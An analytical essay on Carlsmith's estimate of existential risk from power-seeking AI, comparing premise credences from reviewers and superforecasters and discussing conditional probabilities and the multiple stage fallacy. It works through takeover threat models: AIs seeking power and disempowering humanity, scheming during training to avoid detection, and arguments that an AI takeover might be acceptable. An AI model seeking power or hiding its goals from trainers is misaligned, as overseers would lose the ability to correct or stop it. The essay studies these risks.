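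He also notes that people have never had to rely on sharing exactly the same values. They limit each other's power, partly so that nobody has to find out what anyone else would do as dictator of the universe. A commenter on the essay used this to attack the whole line of argument. If adding powerful agents with different values to the world were bad for us, the commenter argued, ordinary population growth would be too, and the commenter doubted that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. That is a fair objection to fearing every AI whose values differ from ours, but it has less force against the sixth premise, because new people join a world in which others can restrain them, and the premise assumes that nobody can restrain the AIs.

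## How much does the total depend on how narrow the target is?

Carlsmith's total is the product of six credences, so changing any one of them changes the total by the same proportion. Halving any one would halve the 5.1 percent. The credences differ in how far they can rise before they reach 100 percent.

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Total if this premise alone were certain |
|---|---|---|
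| Possibility | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Raising the probability of the alignment difficulty premise from 40 to 80 percent doubles the total. Raising the catastrophe premise from 95 to 100 percent increases the total by only about a twentieth, or a quarter of a percentage point. Fragility bears most directly on the catastrophe premise, which has the least room to raise the total. It could have a larger effect by giving nearly aligned AIs a stronger motive to take over. If it raised the power-seeking premise from 65 to 80 percent, the total would be 6.3 percent.

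Doubts about fragility could change the total more. A reader who thought a future run by AIs had a 50 percent chance of being a catastrophe would reduce the total to 2.7 percent. But 50 percent is hard to justify when the AIs have already done enormous damage and removed everyone from power.

### A model with two possible targets

These calculations change one credence and hold the rest fixed. But someone who changes their mind about how narrow the target is may have reason to change several credences at once. A small model illustrates the effect. Its inputs are invented, not estimates by Carlsmith or anyone else.

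Suppose the target is either narrow or wide, with a 50 percent chance of each. "Narrow" here combines a small set of acceptable goals with fragile values, although the two can come apart. The first two premises have a joint probability of 52 percent in both cases. The other four have these probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | If the target is narrow | If the target is wide |
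|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 10% |
| Power-seeking | 70% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 42% | 7% |
| Catastrophe | 95.5% | 50% |

Suppose there are 100,000 cases in which APS systems are possible and there are strong incentives to build them. The target is narrow in 50,000 and wide in the other 50,000. Alignment is much harder in 70 percent of the narrow cases (35,000) and 10 percent of the wide ones (5,000). That is 40,000 of the 100,000 cases, so the credence for alignment difficulty is 40 percent.

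Of the 40,000 remaining cases, 35,000 (87.5 percent) have a narrow target, so the cases are no longer evenly divided. Anyone who assumes that alignment is hard, as the power-seeking premise requires, should therefore think the target is probably narrow. This makes the probability of power-seeking 0.875 × 70% + 0.125 × 30%, or 65 percent. The same step works for the other two premises.

| Premises assumed true so far | Narrow cases left | Wide cases left | Share of cases that survived this premise | Chance that the target is narrow |
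|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility and incentives | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | 50% |
| + Alignment difficulty | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40% | 87.5% |
| + Power-seeking | 24,500 | 1,500 | 65% | 94.2% |
| + Disempowerment | 10,290 | 105 | 40% | 99.0% |
| + Catastrophe | 9,827 | 53 | 95% | 99.5% |

The fourth column reproduces Carlsmith's credences of 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. About 9,880 of the 100,000 cases end in catastrophe, and multiplying that share by the 52 percent probability of the first two premises gives his total of 5.1 percent. That total is an average of about 10.2 percent if the target is narrow and 0.05 percent if it is wide.

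Suppose someone agreed with every input but judged each premise separately, without asking what the earlier premises implied about the target. They would average the two columns of inputs and get 40, 50, 24.5 and about 73 percent. Multiplying these by the 52 percent gives a total of only 1.9 percent. Each average is reasonable by itself, but multiplying them leaves out the fact that the same narrow target would make all four premises more likely.

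*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model, gives the general formula:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

In the two-target model, the probability of alignment difficulty averages 0.40 and the probability of power-seeking averages 0.50. Multiplying these averages gives 0.20, but the true average of the product is 0.26. The difference of 0.06 is the covariance, which measures how far the two probabilities tend to be high or low together. The computer model treats uncertainty about each of the six probabilities as independent, although the article accepts that the covariances are probably not zero.

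### What the six credences can't reveal

Quite different assumptions fit Carlsmith's numbers equally well. If the width of the target affects only alignment difficulty, still at 70 percent if narrow and 10 percent if wide, and the later premises stay at 65, 40 and 95 percent in both cases, then his credences and the overall total of 5.1 percent are unchanged. The total is then 9.0 percent given a narrow target and 1.3 percent given a wide one. A narrow target is therefore seven times as dangerous as a wide one, compared with nearly two hundred times in the first model.

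The second version seems more accurate about disempowerment. Rapid progress, competition and insecure computers would make it hard to stop power-seeking AIs even if most goals were acceptable, so a drop from 42 to 7 percent is difficult to defend. A wide target might greatly reduce the risk, but probably not to one in two thousand.

Both models have the same limit on how much the total can rise if a reader becomes certain that the target is narrow. A reader who starts with a 50 percent probability that it is narrow and accepts the 5.1 percent total can at most double that total, whatever the other inputs are. This is because the total is then the average of two probabilities, which is never less than half of the larger one. A reader who starts at 20 percent could in principle multiply the total by five. Becoming certain that the target is wide could reduce the total to almost nothing, or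 hardly change it if most of the danger comes from poor aim.

Reporting only the more likely case can also be misleading. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but prefers to emphasise that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. In the first two-target model, a reader who gave the wide target 51 percent could say that the risk is probably about 0.05 percent, even though the average would be 5.0 percent. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* argues that decisions should be based on the average, and that adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's credences lowers the median without making the world any safer.

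### The multiple stage fallacy

Carlsmith warns that a long argument can distort the total in three ways. People may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also avoid very high credences, so that every extra premise lowers the product. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

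Yudkowsky calls a similar set of mistakes the *multiple stage fallacy*. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of how the election forecaster Nate Silver underestimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided Trump's path into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, instead of the view he would have held after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Those wins would have taught him something about the voters, and so about the contests that remained.

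The 1.9 percent result comes from this mistake. Labeling a column "given the earlier premises" doesn't prevent it, because the reader still has to work out what else would probably be true if those premises were true.

Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) gives a similar example, based on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AIs might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25 percent.

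But Grossi points out that people may need aligned AIs to oversee the others. Methods of oversight that depend on this are unavailable once alignment has failed. If half of the possible methods do, oversight has a 75 percent chance of failing, and the risk rises to about 9.4 percent. If a research ban also counts as a method of oversight, the risk is about 10.4 percent. Grossi gets these figures by assuming that each kind of oversight is equally likely to be the one that works, and acknowledges that this principle of indifference is controversial. The exact increase therefore means little, but the example shows how someone can put the wrong number into the right formula.

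The total also depends on the number of stages. Someone who gives each of six premises at most 80 percent can't get a total above 26 percent. To reach 50 percent, the six credences would have to average about 89 percent. Grossi shows how arbitrary this can be by adding a fifth safeguard to the model for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50 percent chance of failing halves the risk to 3.1 percent. Splitting it into four unknown safeguards, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, reduces the risk to 0.39 percent without any new evidence about AI.

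In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue about his own Harry Potter fan fiction, Yudkowsky rejects the whole method of multiplying probabilities. A critic puts his chances of great success at 5 percent by multiplying 80 percent for staying enthusiastic, 50 percent for writing fast enough, 25 percent for writing the story as well as he imagines it and 50 percent for learning quickly. Yudkowsky's character replies that a writer who stays enthusiastic is more likely to write quickly, and that a book can succeed even if one of these things goes wrong. He adds that car mechanics give electrical failures a higher total probability when asked separately about a dead battery, a faulty alternator and bad spark plugs than when asked about electrical failures in general. Another character doubts that any correction for these biases would be worth making.

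### Carlsmith's replies and the shorter argument

Rob Bensinger raised the objection in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He thought a 5 percent chance of catastrophe was far too low and suspected the multiple stage fallacy was responsible.

Carlsmith took the worry seriously, but replied that treating a claim as a single step can hide how many separate things must happen for it to be true. He also considered which of his premises could be false if power-seeking AI still caused a catastrophe by 2070. He thought almost any such catastrophe would involve the last three, and that the possibility premise was a fairly weak condition. That left the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that wasn't attractive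 to deploy.

Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 percent. His report adds only a percentage point or two for them, which is between about 16 and 28 percent of the total. He invited critics to describe scenarios that deserved more weight, and said he had not yet heard any that could plausibly account for more than two thirds of the risk.

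Carlsmith also restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises:

| Shorter premise | Credence, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| APS systems will be possible and financially feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| Alignment will be much harder than building dangerous systems that are attractive to deploy | 35% |
| Such systems will disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe | 20% |

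The probabilities in the shorter version multiply to 4.6 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. This is slightly lower than the longer version's total, though one might have expected it to be higher if long arguments had pushed his estimate down. He gives the last three premises 20 percent when he combines them, whereas in the longer version they multiply to 24.7 percent.

This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because the two estimates aren't independent. Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he tried to keep his figures consistent. The appendix also restates the argument in positive terms, as a series of ways things could turn out fine. This can't change the total if the credences stay the same, since a 60 percent chance that alignment won't be much harder is the same as a 40 percent chance that it will. Rewording might help a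 reader notice a poor estimate, but Carlsmith doubted that either exercise did much to remove bias.

A shorter argument also doesn't remove the need to think about the target. The 20 percent estimate still rests on the assumption that alignment is hard, so it should reflect what that implies about how narrow the target is. Readers have fewer chances to forget this in a shorter argument, but it is harder for them to see where it matters.

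jefftk and Gregory Lewis also defend breaking an estimate into steps. Yudkowsky had criticised jefftk's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could later be revived. jefftk replies that he did use conditional probabilities and saw only one realistic route to success. He admits that his first attempt had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, but says he had fixed this by the time he wrote a follow-up. He adds that businesses get decent results from the same method when they estimate how many website visitors will become customers. Lewis commented on Carlsmith's draft that good forecasters often break questions down in this way, partly because people tend to overestimate how likely one dramatic event is to lead to another.

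In the same comments, Paul Christiano thought the argument for AI catastrophe does require several things to happen. But he recommended reasoning directly about an underlying cause when it would explain several steps. The width of the target could be one such cause for Carlsmith's premises. Others include how competently people respond to danger and how quickly AI improves, and a fuller model would have to account for them too.

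Such a model would soon become complicated. Comments on *A model based approach to AI existential risk* discuss a workshop that considered the scenarios one has to imagine when judging the power-seeking and disempowerment premises. In some scenarios where alignment is hard, careful developers have still built aligned systems that can help with defence. In others, there have been warning shots and a strong response, every system is misaligned, or one system improves too fast for anybody to react. A single credence has to average over all these scenarios, weighted by how likely the earlier premises make them.

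### Counting a narrow target twice

A reader trying to avoid the multiple stage fallacy could make the opposite mistake and raise the later credences too much. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's credences and then becomes certain that the target is narrow. In the first two-target model, she should raise alignment difficulty from 40 to 70 percent, but power-seeking only from 65 to 70 percent, disempowerment from 40 to 42, and catastrophe from 95 to 95.5. The last three credences are already conditional on alignment being hard, which in the model is strong evidence that the target is narrow, so becoming certain of it changes them little.

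If she overlooked this, she might raise power-seeking to 85 percent, disempowerment to 70 and catastrophe to 99. Her total would be 21 percent, about twice the model's 10.2 percent for a narrow target.

She could still raise her credence in a later premise for a separate reason. For example, evidence that AIs can copy themselves faster than people can shut them down would make disempowerment more likely whether the target was narrow or wide. Another thought experiment showing that few goals are acceptable would not be a separate reason.

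*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that long lists of ways an event could happen can make it seem too likely, just as long lists of requirements can make it seem too unlikely. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one occurs. If all ten describe the same route, the chance is still 10 percent. Someone who lists deceptive AIs, failed repairs and untrustworthy helpers as separate dangers may be counting the difficulty of hitting one narrow target three times.

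A simple precaution is to estimate the whole chain once for a narrow target and once for a wide one, then weight the two totals by how likely each target is. A reader who thought a narrow target 25 percent likely, and otherwise accepted the first model, would get a total of 2.6 percent. If she thought it 75 percent likely, she would get 7.7 percent. Her view of the target would affect the total only through this weight, so she would not have to remember at each premise how much of it she had already counted.

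## Do the reviewers' probabilities follow their views on fragility?

If the narrow-target claim drives people's estimates of the risk, people who think few goals are safe, or that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, should give higher probabilities than people who don't. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report, and their reviews allow a rough test of this.

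Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Four of the reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are forecasters, Nate Soares and Neel Nanda work on AI safety, and Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the debate about AI. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

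On its review form, Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers to comment on each part of the argument and give a rough probability for each premise. The form had no questions about how many possible goals would be safe or how fragile human values are, so the reviewers discussed these only if they chose to.

### Twelve sets of probabilities

The table lists the reviewers' credences for the last four premises. Multiplying these four leaves out any disagreement about when APS systems will be possible and whether people will have strong incentives to build them.

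| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product of these four | Stated total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 81% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 63% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 51% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 28% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 23% | 12% |
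| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 5% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | – | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | – | Below 0.001% |

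Soares chose his four figures quickly to check a shorter version of the argument, and his total comes from that version. Kokotajlo's total is higher than the 44 percent he would get by multiplying his six credences, because he thinks long chains of premises push estimates down. Carlsmith suspects that the anonymous computer scientist misread the catastrophe premise.

Carlsmith's four credences multiply to just under 10 percent. Of the ten complete sets from reviewers, five give a higher product and five a lower one. Thorstad's figures are far lower than anyone else's. Among the other nine, the credences for alignment difficulty differ by up to a factor of six, and those for catastrophe by a factor of two. Multiplying the credences for power-seeking and disempowerment gives the chance that a hard alignment problem leads to people losing control. That chance differs by a factor of ten, from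 9 percent for the anonymous engineer to 90 percent for Soares.

The reviewers disagree least about the catastrophe premise, where fragility should matter most. If all ten had given that premise 95 percent, their order from most to least worried would be the same. Thorstad, whose overall probability is the lowest, gives the premise 98 percent, as does Kokotajlo, whose overall probability is among the highest.

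### Who says that few goals are safe?

Carlsmith wrote a brief summary of each reviewer's main objections. The table combines those summaries with longer comments by Soares, Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner.

| Reviewer | View on how many goals are safe | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | None stated directly | Too little time, careless deployment, poor response to warnings |
| Kokotajlo | None mentioned | Short timelines, few useful warnings, poor response |
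| Lifland | None mentioned | Many developers could each cause a disaster |
| Nanda | None mentioned | Biased decisions about deployment, importance of warning shots |
| Levinstein | None mentioned | Balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs |
| Tarsney | None mentioned | Large failures are avoidable, and perhaps people should empower AIs |
| Anonymous engineer | None mentioned | Warning shots and feedback prevent large failures |
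| Aschenbrenner | Many, since slightly wrong goals could be fine | Misaligned AIs are fairly easy to stop |
| Garfinkel | Few goals, but nearly all ways of behaving | Training can discourage power-seeking |
| Thorstad | None mentioned | Doubts about instrumental convergence and permanent disempowerment |
| Wallace | None mentioned | Building APS systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous computer scientist | None mentioned | Human misuse of AI |

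Only Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel clearly take a position on whether the target is narrow, though a short summary can easily leave out a view that a reviewer mentions in passing. Both give low total probabilities, which fits the idea that people who think the target is wide worry less. But none of the most worried reviewers gives the small number of safe goals as a main reason for worrying.

### Soares expects failure even if alignment is only fairly hard

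In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't extraordinarily difficult. It only has to be too hard to solve between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable AI and the time somebody deploys one. His high estimate therefore doesn't seem to rest on a narrow target, even though his later book with Yudkowsky argues that training will give AIs alien motives.

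Soares compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that new code will have no bugs. The comparison is more about aim than about the size of the target, because most programs can be written correctly in countless ways, but a first draft usually has something wrong with it. He also cites human evolution, as he and Yudkowsky later did in their book.

Soares gives a high probability to the alignment difficulty premise partly because he expects people to deploy systems that don't look very safe. He imagines a team that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer appear. In another example, a government has already deployed a copy of a dangerous system, so the team that built the system decides its own deployment would be less risky. If developers behave like this, an AI can be attractive enough to deploy even when its goals are obviously bad.

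He also thinks a useful warning shot is unlikely, because few AIs would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He doubts that people would make good use of a warning if they got one. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and predicts that it won't even lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

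Carlsmith found the example of the virus experiments fairly compelling, but he noted that people reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon and killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would fail in just that way.

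Carlsmith also expects developers to spend years working with systems that resemble the dangerous ones, learning from limited deployments and withdrawing systems that cause problems. He gives some probability to alignment being easy because AIs simply do what people train them to do. He attributed his disagreement with Soares to many differences of this kind, including how fast AI will improve and how competently people will respond. In response to one criticism, he said he was considering a higher credence for disempowerment because anything able to cause a trillion dollars of damage might also be able to take over.

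One commenter on the exchange thought that people's estimates might differ mainly because they disagree about whether training produces unintended goals. This commenter had seen worrying signs, but no decisive argument that powerful AIs would usually end up with such goals. Another commenter strongly disagreed, and thought that optimists were more badly wrong about global coordination and about specifying what an AI should do.

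### Kokotajlo and Nanda agree about alignment

Kokotajlo and Nanda give nearly the same credence to alignment difficulty, 75 and 70 percent, and the same credence to catastrophe. Yet the product of Kokotajlo's credences in the four premises is more than twice Nanda's. Almost all the difference comes from the two premises between those two, to which Kokotajlo gives 90 and 95 percent and Nanda gives 63 and 64.

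According to Carlsmith's summary, Kokotajlo thinks much of other people's optimism depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways we could fail to get suitable ones. He also expects society to respond poorly, and thinks disempowerment is very likely once AIs have caused failures on the scale of a trillion dollars. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to treat warning shots as a separate variable. He also thought Carlsmith focused too much on rational decisions and too little on people's biases when discussing deployment.

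These reviewers hardly disagree about how hard alignment is. They could agree on the number of safe goals and still reach these different totals, because they have different expectations about what people will do when something goes wrong.

### Does the argument treat safety as the default?

Soares and Lifland both object to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that six things will all happen and lead to catastrophe, so people survive if any one of them doesn't happen. Both reviewers think it would be at least as natural to ask what has to go right for people to survive.

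Soares shows how much the framing can matter. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain might give each premise about 50 percent. Six premises then give a risk of 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, while three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the method. Carlsmith's positive rewording doesn't reassure him, because it still lists several ways to survive, any one of which is enough.

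Soares offers an argument in which survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold. In his example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes the chance of survival only 22.5 percent. Soares does not endorse those figures, but he wants people to explain how they reconcile an estimate reached this way with one reached by Carlsmith's method.

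Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might survive with less time, or a less competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If people had a 40 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition was missing, the overall chance of survival would be about 54 percent rather than 22.5 percent.

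Lifland makes a similar point using board games, in which players often aim for a position from which they will probably win. He thinks the six premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI or group of AIs will disempower humanity, when they should also ask whether the world will ever reach a position in which no developer is going to deploy such a system. That danger could last longer than people expect. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that somebody would deploy a catastrophic system, the chance that it would happen within 40 years would be about 55 percent.

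Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether people reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of an excellent future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people will misuse aligned AIs and whether some unrelated disaster will come first. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes has to know which states are stable.

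On this view, people survive in only a narrow range of the ways history could go, which is different from saying that only a narrow range of goals is safe. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if nearly all goals were safe, the world could still be in danger if hundreds of developers each had a small chance of making a mistake. Safe goals could also be rare without this leading to disaster, if one careful team gave its AI safe goals and that AI stopped anyone from deploying a dangerous one. Soares himself thinks people need an AI to do something like this.

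If safe goals were rare, each developer would still be more likely to fail, so someone who believes they are rare has an extra reason to see catastrophe as the default. But listing the things that must go right doesn't show how likely each one is, just as counting bad goals doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

The complaint hardly changes Lifland's own calculation. His six credences multiply to exactly 30 percent, the total he gives, though he would put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent.

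### Garfinkel counts behaviours instead of goals

Garfinkel is the clearest example of a reviewer who believes the target is narrow but isn't very worried. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he accepts that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best plan would include harmful ways of gaining power. He still gives alignment difficulty a probability of only 15 percent, because he doubts that we can infer much from this about the AIs that people will train.

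He illustrates this with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on gives the car vastly more options. If the car can then choose among ten speeds at three different moments, there are 1,000 possible journeys with the engine on and only one with it off. With a hundred speeds, there would be a million with it on. But in either case, a trainer who wants the engine off needs to discourage only one action, turning it on, and the extra journeys don't make that any harder.

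Training a real AI is more complicated, since the AI will meet situations its trainers never tested. Garfinkel imagines a robot whose trainers punish it for anything close to violence and for using the one fire exit in its training building. In a new building, the robot uses the fire exits because it has learned to avoid only that particular door. It is misaligned but still not violent. He thinks training that consistently discouraged coercion would produce an AI that conquers the world only if the lesson carried over extremely badly.

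He then makes a counting argument of his own. Only a tiny share of all possible *policies*, meaning complete sets of responses to situations, would succeed in conquering the world, so random flaws in training are unlikely to produce one. Many of the policies between a helpful assistant and a world conqueror would also involve clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, which trainers would probably notice and discourage.

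Garfinkel suspects that talk of "objectives" makes safe behaviour sound more delicate than it is. Human couch potatoes don't seem to depend on perfectly balanced goals, but one might imagine that an AI couch potato would, like an object kept still by thousands of rockets strapped to it. He also points out that it would be easy to make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but that no normal way of making trousers produces them by accident. He considers it an open question whether a murderous AI is more like a plane crash or a pair of exploding trousers.

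Carlsmith liked the trousers example, and said that the outlook would be better if power-seeking were not a natural way for APS systems to fail. He was less impressed by the couch potato example, because a couch potato would still do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. The AIs that worry him would be far better than people at science, hacking and persuasion, so even modest desires might have dangerous results. But he admitted that excellent scientists can resemble couch potatoes in many ways, so scientific ability need not bring much interest in power.

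Carlsmith mainly replied that an AI that schemed during training might never make the clumsy attempts Garfinkel expects people to catch. Garfinkel agreed that planning might add substantially to the risk, because an AI could work out a dangerous plan without trying any part of it in public. Carlsmith acknowledged that his scenario is "a pretty specific kind of story" and that he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

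Carlsmith also noticed that power-seeking seems like the default when one thinks about objectives, since so many of them would give an AI a reason to want power. When one thinks about policies, world conquest looks like one odd behaviour among many, with no obvious reason to expect it. Whether the target seems narrow or wide for the same AI therefore depends on whether one counts objectives or behaviours. Garfinkel's low credence comes largely from preferring to count behaviours and from thinking that training can shape them.

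Garfinkel gives a 75 percent probability that losing control to AI would be a catastrophe. He doesn't go higher because an AI might resemble a benign dictator who governs well but refuses to give up power. Also, if people stayed in charge, they might mistreat AIs, in which case losing control by accident could be the better outcome. He later wrote that his overall estimate of 0.4 percent surprised him, since he would have guessed a couple of percent, and that multiplying so many premises might have lowered it a little.

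### Aschenbrenner and value fragility

The clearest dispute about fragility is between Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Both give alignment difficulty 40 percent and power-seeking 65 percent. They differ on only three premises, and Aschenbrenner's probability is lower on each: 25 percent for APS systems by 2070, 20 percent for disempowerment (Carlsmith gives 40), and 50 percent for catastrophe (Carlsmith gives 95).

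On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner argues that the world already contains powerful agents with bad goals, and that others keep them in check. His examples are China, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, and Amazon. If an AI began to do serious damage, he says, people could use other AIs against it, cut off its supply of computer chips or destroy its data centres. Carlsmith replied that competition among misaligned AIs would not necessarily protect people, because competition among humans does not make chimpanzees safer. He also thought that if nobody knew how to align such systems, everyone who built them would probably build misaligned ones.

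On catastrophe, Aschenbrenner expects people to fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, and to win, so the AIs that do take over would mostly be ones people had little wish to stop. He imagines an AI that maximises a country's economic output, properly understood, and so neglects opera a little. In his view this would be no worse than how society works now, and he compares it to losing an election to a party one dislikes. He also thinks an AI might have better values than people do, since evolution, though crude, produced sophisticated morality.

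Carlsmith disagreed about which AIs would succeed in taking over. He thought that in most takeovers people would have wanted to stop the AIs and failed, so there would be little reason to expect the AIs' flaws to be mild. He also appealed to value fragility by name, writing that the set of values people would be happy to see an AI pursue to the extreme is "actually quite small", and that maximising economic output would probably break its present link with human welfare. But he added that there were important questions about fragility, including some that Aschenbrenner had raised, and that he hoped to think about them more.

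In this exchange, the probabilities match opinions about fragility as one would expect, but the effect on the total is moderate. If Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 95 percent for catastrophe, his four-premise product would rise from 2.6 to 4.9 percent. If he instead accepted Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment, it would rise to 5.2 percent. His trust in people's ability to stop a misaligned AI therefore affects his total about as much as his doubts about fragility do.

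### Thorstad's one in five million

Thorstad's total is one in five million. He gives 0.1 percent to alignment difficulty and 0.5 percent to disempowerment, which together account for nearly all of the gap between him and the other reviewers. If he replaced both with Carlsmith's 40 percent, his four-premise product would rise more than thirty-thousandfold, to 4.7 percent.

According to Carlsmith's summary, Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and was sceptical about permanent disempowerment. He has since argued that more power would help even a toad achieve its goals, but that this doesn't mean toads are disposed to overthrow humanity. His more recent example of an AI that slightly overvalues green tea suggests he thinks many imperfect goals are safe. That view could help explain the 0.1 percent, although he published the example years after the review.

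But his 98 percent for catastrophe shows that he doesn't expect a good future if AIs take over. He may believe in value fragility, or he might simply think that a permanent loss of control would be terrible. Whatever his reason, the figure has almost no effect on his total because he considers a takeover so unlikely.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the 21 first answered alone, then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform. They gave their final answers in May 2023.

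| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Total | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that alignment would be hard, but their overall probability of disaster was much lower. The largest disagreement is about disempowerment, which Carlsmith considered eight times as likely as they did.

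The forecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the total they gave directly. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product. Suppose three people give two premises 20 and 90 percent, 90 and 20 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. Both medians are 20 percent, so they multiply to 4 percent, but the median of the three people's products is 18 percent. Some forecasters may also have raised their totals to allow for the multiple stage fallacy, which their form included a question about.

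In answers to separate questions, they gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. If it did arrive by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They may therefore disagree with Carlsmith partly about when a catastrophe would happen.

The forecasters' median of 40 percent for catastrophe could mean that they doubt value fragility, but we can't tell their reasons from a median. Some might have thought that AIs would treat people well, and others that a world of flourishing AIs would be valuable even without people in charge. Carlsmith regards the catastrophe premise as largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

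Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk only a little in response to the project as a whole. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. Still, he reasoned that he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had given higher numbers, so he had to become at least somewhat less confident when they gave lower ones.

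### What else could explain the pattern?

Reviewers who think alignment is hard also tend to think the consequences would be hard to contain. Eleven of the twelve gave usable figures for alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment. Ranking these eleven by their credence in alignment difficulty, and again by the chance they give that a hard alignment problem leads to disempowerment, gives a correlation of 0.56 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

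The number comes from so few people that leaving out two of them, Wallace and the anonymous engineer, raises it to 0.98. Wallace doubts that alignment will be much harder, because he suspects that people will have to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system. But if it is much harder, he gives a 71 percent chance of disempowerment. The engineer thinks alignment will probably be hard, but gives only a 10 percent chance of large failures, expecting smaller ones to come first and people to learn from them.

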